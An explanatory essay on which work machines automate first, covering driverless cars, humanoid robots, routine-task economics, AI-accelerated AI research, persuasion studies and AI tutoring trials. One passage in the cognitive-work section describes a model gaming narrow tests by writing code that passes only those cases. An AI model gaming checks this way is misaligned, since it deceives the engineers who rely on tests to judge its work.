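| Missing inborn wiring (Zador) | Slow progress until training has supplied the basic skills, then faster progress as new robots start with them |
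| Too little data | Rapid progress in many kinds of physical work, as happened with language |
| Cost of hardware | Impressive abilities, but few sales until robots become cheaper or faster |
| Safety | Robots spread first where people are absent, and more slowly in hospitals and homes |
| Unpredictable surroundings | Progress first in places that resemble each other, and later in places where the unusual is common |

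### Driving

Driving is the best test of these explanations so far because it has received far more money and data than most physical work. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, which placed tasks on a spectrum. Arithmetic was at one end because it needs only well-understood rules. A mortgage decision was similar if a lender could reduce it to a rule about credit scores, as *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* recounts. Tasks that depend on recognising patterns, such as driving a truck through traffic, were at the other end.

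A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. Frey and Osborne report that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour, because the turn depends on so many things at once. Their view was reasonable at the time. The year they published this, the US military held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered less than eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course.

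In October 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota cars to drive themselves. Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody could write down all the rules that drivers follow, since much of driving relies on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. But they wrongly assumed that engineers would have to write the rules, when computers could instead learn many of the patterns from examples. In 2013 Frey and Osborne went to the other extreme and argued that truck driving would soon be automated.

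Google's project became the company Waymo, which by November 2026 was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the number of miles and the difference are both large. On this measure, machines do much better than the "acceptable" work that Nilsson's test requires, at least on the roads where Waymo operates.

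Waymo's driverless cars drive well on average but have still been taken off some roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Fortune reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

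On an ordinary day, a freeway is simpler than a city street because it has no pedestrians and no left turns across traffic. The cars failed when construction work and the police changed the usual traffic pattern. Moravec described this kind of surprise. Counts of injury crashes don't include such failures if nobody gets hurt. The failures also suggest that more ordinary driving data may not be enough, because most miles contain no surprises.

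The slow arrival of driverless cars suggests that a lack of data was not the only obstacle. Companies could record millions of human drivers, and they could use ordinary cars instead of inventing new machines. Even so, about 16 years passed between Google's announcement and half a million rides a week. Companies spent some of that time improving the technology, and some proving that it was safe and getting permission to use it. Narayanan concludes that governments had many years to prepare for driverless cars after it was clear that they would probably work.

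Driving is also easier than much physical work in that a car mainly has to avoid touching things, on roads that engineers have already marked and signposted. A plumber has to touch, twist and push things, often out of sight behind a wall. Taxi drivers also do more than drive, and Waymo still needs people to clean and charge its cars and to give remote advice when the software can't determine with confidence how to proceed.

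### General-purpose robots

Most robots today work in places that people have simplified for them. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses. Many carry shelves or carts across flat floors, and some work in areas closed to people. These robots are useful even though they can do little else, as were the farm machines that took over most agricultural work.

Langlois argues that specialised machines will still make economic sense even if more general ones become possible. A general-purpose robot is most attractive where the work is too varied, or there is too little of it, to justify a special machine. Several companies are building humanoid robots for such work, because a robot shaped like a person can in principle use the stairs, shelves and tools made for people. Their videos can make the robots look closer to ready than they are, because a company can film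 a task many times and publish the best attempt, or have a person control the robot from another room. Such videos don't show whether the robot can do the task all day, as a paying customer needs.

In 2024 Agility Robotics signed a paid contract with the logistics company GXO for its humanoid robot, Digit. At a warehouse in Georgia, Digit robots pick up plastic containers and put them on a conveyor. In November 2025 Agility announced that the robots had moved more than 100,000 containers there. That is roughly 200 a day since the contract began, which one person could probably move in an hour or two. The robots are doing real work, but only one task, with containers that are all much alike.

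Another company, Figure, tested its robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that over 11 months the robots had run for about 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The running time is less than a full-time employee works in a year. A factory is also a favourable place for such a test, since the parts arrive in a known position and the fixture doesn't move.

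Homes are harder because each one is different and none is arranged for a robot. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested two-armed wheeled robots in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though they did not always succeed. After training in about 100 places, the system did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is some of the best evidence that a lack of varied data is a large part of the problem. But it was a research demonstration with a limited set of chores, and no household was relying on the robots.

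In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. For chores NEO could not yet do alone, 1X planned to let its employees operate it remotely with the customer's permission, so a person would still be doing the work even though a family might be satisfied with the result.

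These robot trials are from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the best machines can do now. They still show why selling a robot is weak evidence that it has automated a job. To tell whether NEO had replaced a cleaner, we would need to know how many hours it worked without an operator and how often somebody had to finish the job. The remote operators also produce recordings that 1X can use for training, so selling robots that can't yet work alone is one way to ease the shortage of robot data.

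## Cognitive work: from written rules to learning from data and feedback

When Levy and Murnane judged in 2004 that computers would struggle to drive, they were applying a theory they had published a year earlier with a fellow economist, David Autor. The theory, set out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), shaped research on computers and jobs for the next two decades. It starts from what a computer does, which is to carry out stored instructions quickly and accurately. The Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, was arguably the first machine of this kind.

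Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. By this definition, adding up 5,000 figures without a mistake was routine, even though most people find it hard, and reading a scrawled cheque was not, even though almost any adult can do it. They also separated cognitive tasks from manual ones, which gave four kinds of work, and they expected computers to affect each kind differently.

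| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, connecting telephone calls. Computers replace workers. | Solving unfamiliar problems, persuading, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Fitting windscreens on an assembly line. Computers replace workers. | Driving through city traffic. Computers have little effect either way. |

In the theory, the falling price of computing drives change. Output is Q = (L + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where L is the routine work people do, C is the routine work computers do, N is non-routine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Because L and C are added together, employers will pay a person no more for a unit of routine work than it costs to have a computer do it. Computers can't replace people in non-routine work, but they make that work more valuable. For example, a lawyer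 can do better legal research with a better tool for searching past cases.

Suppose β is one half, output sells for $1 a unit and a unit of computing costs 50 cents. Both kinds of work then pay 50 cents a unit. If the price of computing halves, routine work pays only 25 cents a unit. Firms use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work, and the pay for non-routine work doubles to $1 a unit. Consider a bookkeeper who can do either two units of routine work or one unit of non-routine work in an hour. Before the price fell, the bookkeeper could earn $1 an hour from routine work or 50 cents from non-routine work. Afterwards, routine work pays 50 cents an hour and non-routine work pays $1, so the bookkeeper has a good reason to switch.

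To test the theory, Autor and colleagues combined a government handbook of job descriptions with data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more non-routine cognitive work. This shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and it occurred among workers at every level of education. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the shift was small in the same industries. They estimated that the theory could explain 60% of the growth in demand for college graduates relative to other workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from jobs that kept their titles while their tasks changed.

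The timing is good evidence that computers were involved, but not proof. Autor and colleagues would have liked to compare two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers. They did check two other explanations, the workforce's rising education and women's changing role in it, and found that neither was the main cause.

### The hollowing-out of middle-wage jobs

Economists also used the theory to explain why jobs in the middle of the pay scale were disappearing. Clerical work, bookkeeping and repetitive factory work paid middling wages and consisted largely of routine tasks. Managers and engineers earned more and did mostly non-routine cognitive work. Cleaners and waiters earned less, but their work was also non-routine because they had to move around cluttered, unpredictable rooms. Cheap computers would therefore remove jobs from the middle while employment grew at both ends,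 which economists call polarization.

The theory explains the number of jobs better than it explains pay. Between 1960 and 2000, the earnings of American workers at the 90th percentile rose from 1.81 to 2.27 times the median. Median earnings also rose slightly relative to the 10th percentile, from 2.75 to 2.86 times, although they might have lost ground if computers mainly hurt middle-wage workers. One possible reason is that people who lost middle-wage jobs competed for low-paid ones and held down wages there.

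In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) also lists possible causes other than computers: foreign trade, offshoring, weaker unions, a less effective minimum wage and changes in tax policy. He warns that the effect of any one cause is hard to isolate. Offshoring, for instance, depends on computers and cheap communications. In a poll he reports, 43% of leading academic economists agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages in the US, while 28% disagreed.

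Autor explained polarization using an observation by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." Autor called this Polanyi's paradox, and drivers' tacit knowledge is an example. The paradox limits automation because a programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing instructions for it. Computers could multiply numbers early on because people can describe how to do it, but people can't say exactly how they organise a closet or come up with a hypothesis. Autor thought computers were often worse at such tasks than preschool children.

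### Learning without a description

The paradox prevents automation only if somebody has to write the instructions. Autor and colleagues used cheques to illustrate non-routine work, but by 1998 a neural network built by Yann LeCun and colleagues was already reading several million cheques a day. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks only in a footnote to their 2003 paper, where they said the networks had played little part in the computer revolution so far. That was fair for the economy as a whole, but it meant their theory left out the technology that would later undermine it.

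To train such a network, people collect thousands of pictures of handwritten digits and label each one with the right answer. The network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which it uses to turn a picture into a probability for each digit. The weights start random, so the network might at first give a picture of a 7 only a 10% probability of being a 7. The training software then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. If E is the error and w is a weight, the software replaces w with w − η(dE/dw), where η is a small number that keeps each step short. It repeats this for picture after picture until the network is usually right. The engineers then test the network on pictures left out of training, to check that it hasn't just memorised the answers.

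The people who label the pictures only have to recognise a 7, which they can do without knowing how, so nobody has to explain what makes it look like a 7.

Labelling data is slow, but a model can learn from text without labels. Engineers can hide the next word in a document, have the model predict it, and use the real word as the answer. If the document is an English letter followed by its French translation, the model predicts the French words better once it has learned how the two languages correspond. A comment describing the next few lines of a computer program is equally useful for learning to program. The internet contained enormous numbers of letters, translations and programs, so the same method worked for writing, translation and programming at about the same time, though none of these had been routine by the 2003 definition.

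A model trained this way learns from bad programs as well as good ones, and a finished program doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it. Reinforcement learning partly solves these problems by letting the model practise. Suppose a model tries 20 times to fix a bug, and three of its attempts pass the program's tests. The training software then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in those three attempts. Nobody has to know the correct fix in advance, as long as the tests can distinguish a correct fix from a wrong one.

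Machines can also surpass human experts through practice. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version of its Go program without any human games. The program learned by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. It became stronger than the version that had beaten the world's best players. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) point out in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that where results are this easy to check, a machine's ability can exceed that of the best human workers.

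But a model learns whatever the check rewards. If a program's tests cover only three cases, a model can pass them by writing code that works only in those cases. An engineer may not spot this by looking at the model's weights, because there are billions of them and they don't form a readable list of rules. In that sense the machine's knowledge is as tacit as a driver's, and employers have to judge it by its results.

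### What predicts early automation now

If "routine" meant any task that a computer can do, the old theory would still hold, but nobody could tell which tasks were routine until a machine had done them. Four other properties of a task are better guides to how early machines will learn it.

The first two concern learning. Plentiful recorded examples give a model something to imitate, and easy, reliable checking lets it practise. To some extent, each can make up for a lack of the other. A model could learn Go without human examples because the results can be checked perfectly. Novels are hard to grade, but there are millions of them to learn from. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite an economic model by Farboodi and colleagues, who also emphasise checking, along with how often a task produces a signal of success or failure.

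The other two properties have more to do with using the machine. If a task's inputs and outputs are digital, software can do all of it without a robot or someone to type in the facts. If errors are tolerable, an employer can start using the machine before it is perfect. A bad first draft wastes a few minutes, but the employer may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

The ratings below are rough judgements about four kinds of work.

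| Work | Recorded examples | Checking | Digital inputs and outputs | Tolerance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Very many, often public | Cheap for whether code passes its tests, harder for security and design | Almost entirely | High before release |
| Bookkeeping | Many, but mostly private | Cheap for totals, harder for individual entries | Almost entirely, apart from paper receipts | Moderate until money moves or the firm files its accounts |
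| Scientific research | Many papers, but few records of failures | Cheap for some proofs and calculations, slow for laboratory work | Entirely in mathematics, partly elsewhere | High for ideas, low for trials on patients |
| Senior management | Few, often without the reasons | Slow and confused by luck | Partly | Low for large decisions |

Programming does well on all four, though the table doesn't separate deciding what a program should do from deciding how to write it. A test that shows a program runs doesn't show that anyone needed it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the model made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of the model for each instruction.

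Bookkeeping was a standard example of routine work, and ordinary software took over its arithmetic long ago. Much of what remains involves working out what a payment was for. If a bookkeeper records a $900 laptop as travel, the books still balance, so a system has to know something about the firm to catch the mistake. Even so, bookkeeping is easier to hand over than many of the tasks that go with it. If property managers lost the tasks that people already give to Anthropic's Claude models, they would do less bookkeeping and spend more of their time negotiating contracts and dealing with the people involved, according to Anthropic.

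Science is too varied for a single rating. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun a published study's code on its data and get the same results, so it covers only digital work with known answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling 15 months later. Deciding what to study is much harder to check than reproducing a result. A biologist with a new idea about how a forest recovers from fire might wait ten years to find out whether it is right.

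Senior management is the work least suited to learning from feedback. A chief executive who buys a competitor may not know for years whether it was a good decision, and can't go back and try the alternative. Chief executives also score low, and payroll clerks high, on Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how well tasks suit reinforcement learning. Erdil, however, expected machines to take over much of senior managers' remote work fairly early.

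This disagreement depends partly on whether skills carry over from tasks with good feedback to tasks without it. If practice at programming and mathematics makes a model better at reasoning in general, it may learn to give good business advice without practising on businesses. The same models can already write both code and strategy memos, which gives this idea some support. But employers also need to be able to check the work when deciding whether to trust the machine. A board that can't tell a good memo from one that only sounds good has little reason to let the model decide, even if the model is better than the company's executives.

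Companies can also change how a task scores. Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents on office work. Some start-ups build imitation workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat program and a web browser, where a model can practise a whole job without affecting customers. A shortage of examples may therefore be temporary if a job is valuable enough, but a check that takes ten years is harder to speed up.

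### AI research: first or last?

AI research is the most disputed case, and perhaps the most important, because faster AI research could bring forward the automation of everything else. Those who expect it to be automated early, such as Erdil, can point to all four properties. Researchers work on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of what they do. Many experiments measure whether a change helped, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody.

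The opposite view is that only the easy part of the job has these properties. An experiment on a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a trick that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Researchers can run only a few large experiments, so choosing the right ones matters a great deal. There are few recorded examples of that judgement and feedback on it is slow, which makes it more like senior management than programming.

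Models have been getting better at some of these choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is some evidence that judgement need not come last. But choosing the next step in a project is a smaller decision than choosing the project. Researchers' own choices may also be worse than usual at the points they find difficult.

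Anthropic's figures for its own work show a similar difference between doing research and directing it. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). But Claude "led" only 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share was under 1% in February.

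The 90% figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do or how much it was worth. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring who runs the research, but it is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

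The filing also stated that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research didn't become 45 times faster. Kwa, who works at METR, explains how the two can differ with an example in which engineers spend half their time on things other than coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. A 45-fold increase therefore suggests that they now use far more code for each project, probably including a lot that wasn't worth writing when code took more work to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

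Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of what its models could do had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited more computing power and organisational investment. This is consistent with Anthropic's 90%, because a company can automate most of its coding without its models improving any faster.

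The better comparison is the pace of progress at Anthropic, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined using the company's internal data. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's broader estimate as a doubling of the pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration but lacked decisive evidence, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes.

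Outsiders can't fully check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could also fit a sudden jump by one model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The scores of models that Anthropic had not released make the case for a lasting acceleration stronger.

Estimates also differ on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly a 40-fold gain, finds that far too high, and guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. If the lower figure is right, AI quite plausibly caused most of a twofold acceleration, but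 if the higher one is right, much of it probably came from something else, such as more computing power.

The answer matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

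Google DeepMind's position has become less clear since October. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. Here the term means AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. He may have had newer evidence than the October report, or meant only that AI did a lot of useful work. A lab can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

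OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how researchers use agents and spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how capable the resulting models are. It found that coding agents were speeding up research but still performed unevenly. Tracking these measures together helps to test the two views of AI research, which predict different combinations. If scarce experiments are the main limit, the amount of code should keep rising while the supply of chips sets the pace of progress. If the limit is judgement, labs should run many more experiments without learning much more from them. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on the subject still comes almost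 entirely from what companies choose to release.

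## Social work: skill with people and the demand for a human

Much of a pharmacist's job is social, such as advising patients on side effects and settling billing problems with insurers. Many people expect machines to take over this kind of work last, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that machines lack the skill to persuade, comfort, teach or negotiate. The other is that customers want a person even if a machine would do the work just as well.

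Better AI could make up for machines' lack of skill, but it would not necessarily change a preference for human workers. A patient who only wants to know whether two medicines are safe together should be happy with a machine that is always right. But if the patient wants sympathy from somebody who has been ill, a more accurate machine won't provide it.

Researchers can study skill separately from the demand for a human by varying who does the work while telling everyone the same thing about it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a trial in five British secondary schools, where pupils who got a maths question wrong could chat by text with a tutor. The pupils thought the tutor was human. In randomly chosen sessions, an AI drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them before sending. Pupils in those sessions did at least as well as the others.

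Researchers can study people's preference for human work by changing only the label. Horton, White and Iyengar did this with pictures in 2023 and found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they could not tell it from human work.

### The evidence before chatbots

The main evidence that social work was safe used to come from the labour market. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that the share of US employment in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The share in jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little interaction, including many in engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both.

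Deming also compared a survey of young Americans who started work in the mid-1980s with one of those who started in the mid-2000s. Social skills were a significantly better predictor of wages and full-time employment in the later group. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that the increase was largely confined to people with a college education. The trend therefore offers little help to a warehouse worker without a college education who loses a job to a robot and hopes to move into social work.

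Part of Deming's explanation is that computers were bad at dealing with people. Reading somebody's mood relies on tacit knowledge and on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. In 2013, Frey and Osborne had also listed social intelligence among the main barriers to automation.

The rest of Deming's explanation concerns teamwork. Suppose a project needs an analysis and a presentation. Ann takes two hours to do an analysis and six to prepare a presentation, and Ben takes six and two, so each spends eight hours on a project working alone. If Ann does the analyses for two projects and Ben does the presentations, each spends only four hours, but they also have to explain their work to each other. If that takes an hour each, they still save three hours apiece, but if they keep misunderstanding each other and it takes five, they would do better alone. In his model, social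 skills reduce the time people spend coordinating, and they matter most in varied jobs, where people gain more from dividing up the tasks.

This model also suggests how AI could make social skills less valuable even if AI has none. If Ann can get an AI to produce the presentation in an hour, she no longer needs Ben or the ability to get on with him. Deming's employment data end ten years before ChatGPT's release, and he wrote only that social interaction had been hard to automate "at least so far".

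### Persuasion and therapy

Machines have since become very good at some social tasks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

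| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

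The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI may therefore have won by supplying more information rather than by understanding people better. An employer has no reason to slow the AI down, so this won't protect people who persuade in writing. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

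The distinction may matter more in speech. 294 words take about two minutes to say, and most listeners would interrupt. Changing somebody's mind about a policy is also easier than negotiating with a supplier who wants a higher price. Other comparisons of AI and human persuaders conflict, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context.

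The evidence on therapy is weaker. *The Digital Mirror* describes Heinz and colleagues' trial of a therapy chatbot, which included 210 people with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Symptoms improved, and *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* adds that patients formed a bond with the chatbot comparable to the bond with a human therapist. But the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it shows only that the chatbot was better than no treatment, not that it was as good as a therapist.

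### Teaching: three trials of AI tutors

A teacher needs skill to explain fractions and also has to get 30 children to care about them, which may be easier for an adult the children know. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in real courses and measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

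In this trial the AI helped teachers and did not replace them. The teachers set the aims of each lesson and wrote opening questions for Gemini. Pairs of students then worked with it, and the teacher led a discussion afterwards. Students who were already good at maths gained most. Google and Fab AI estimate that a student who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD, and these weaker students are the ones who most need a teacher.

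Oreopoulos and Low ran the second trial over two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose grades whose struggling students would use Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, based on earlier research.

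Most students hardly used Khanmigo, though it was one click away. The typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A human tutor sitting beside the student would have noticed the mistake and spoken up. Software can do that too, and Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically, so the low use may have been partly a design fault.

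Some schools could still choose the Tennessee programme for its price. Good human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD but often costs several thousand dollars a year per student, while the programme cost about $15. If human tutoring cost $3,000, a school would pay 200 times as much for roughly four times the gain. However, the programme did not replace the teacher, because an adult still ran every session.

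An AI assistant appeared to harm students' performance at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors, half of whom got the assistant for their courses. In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with access also participated much less in online coursework.

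Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole effect came from them, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD, which is hard to believe because it would take an average student into the bottom 1%. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences in how they taught or graded could have produced much of the gap. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them, so the trial provides little evidence about AI tutoring, whether as a help or as a replacement.

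A larger trial had the opposite result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD in exams that students took without AI. But FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a trial in which students became less motivated after their teachers got an AI assistant, and students of weaker teachers also did worse in final exams.

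None of these trials removed the teacher. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing replacement, at least for private tutors. Students prepared for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, for an hour with either an AI tutor or an expert human on a video call. A third group watched unrelated videos. The students with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than the third group, and their gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with human tutors. For the verbal part of the exam alone, the study could not establish equivalence. The cheapest AI cost about seven cents a session, compared with a typical $75 for a human tutor.

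But these were young adults who had chosen to take part, and Northcutt and colleagues excluded sessions in which students made little effort. The study left out the problem that limited Khanmigo in Tennessee. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. AI could therefore take over much of the private tutoring of motivated adults well before it could run a class of 12-year-olds. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which AI tutoring doesn't replace.

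### Why people might still want a human

People don't always choose a human when they have the option. In a 2025 field experiment, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and the rest could choose between the two. Of those with a choice, 78% picked the AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and they made 12% more job offers to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. Job interviews are an unusual case, since many people dislike having a stranger judge them, but the result shows that we can't assume people will prefer humans in social work.

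When people do want a human for some work, their reason affects how many jobs the preference protects. Sometimes they want **authenticity**. A memoir interests readers partly because its events happened to the author, and a machine has no such life to describe. People still follow human chess tournaments, though computers play better. But authenticity protects only the part of the work that the audience cares about. A singer could use AI to write and record most of an album and keep her fans, while the songwriters and session musicians lost their work.

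Human service can also be a sign of status. If robots served food cheaply in most restaurants, a human waiter would show that the customers could afford one. This might support some well-paid jobs, but probably not many, because human service would no longer signal status if everyone had it.

Trust is partly a belief about skill. Somebody who wants a human doctor because the machine is unproven may change their mind once it has a good record, as many passengers have with driverless cars. But voters may want a judge or a member of parliament to be a person who has to live under the same laws, and greater accuracy from a machine would not change that.

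**Legal responsibility** is a barrier to replacing workers because a machine can't lose its licence or go to prison. The company that runs it can pay damages, which may be enough for a damaged parcel but not for a wrongful conviction. Even where the law requires a responsible person, it may not protect many jobs. If AI does most of the checking, a pharmacist who could approve 100 prescriptions a day might approve 1,000. A pharmacist would still approve every prescription, but the same number of prescriptions would require only a tenth as many pharmacists for that task. Regulators could limit how many each pharmacist approves, and might have good reason to, since approving one every 30 seconds leaves little time to check it.

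Finally, **rules** can directly reserve work for people. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists there may use it for administrative work. A US school official told LA School Report that when a struggling student needs extra help, "it has to come from a human teacher". Such rules can protect the public from bad machines, but they can also protect workers' jobs when the machines are good. They last only as long as lawmakers and officials want to keep them, and some of the people they hurt are those who can't afford a human therapist and would have used a machine.

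These preferences are probably stronger when the work happens in person. Travel agents, life coaches and online tutors already deal with customers through a screen, where a machine can offer much the same experience. To replace a nanny or a hospice carer, a machine would need a capable robot body as well as the family's trust.

### Could these jobs employ most workers?

Demand for human work may last because people spend the money they save. If machines make food, clothes and software very cheap, households will have more left for things that remain scarce, including other people's attention. The economist Pascual Restrepo uses the term "supplementary" for work that people might keep even though economic growth doesn't depend on it.

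A hypothetical economy has 100 workers and a total income of $10 million a year. People spend a fifth of it on services for which they insist on a human, and machines do everything else. All 100 workers could have jobs in those services, paying an average of $20,000 a year. If machines then doubled the economy's income and people still spent a fifth of it on human services, average pay would rise to $40,000. So there could be enough jobs for everyone, but it is harder to say what they would pay.

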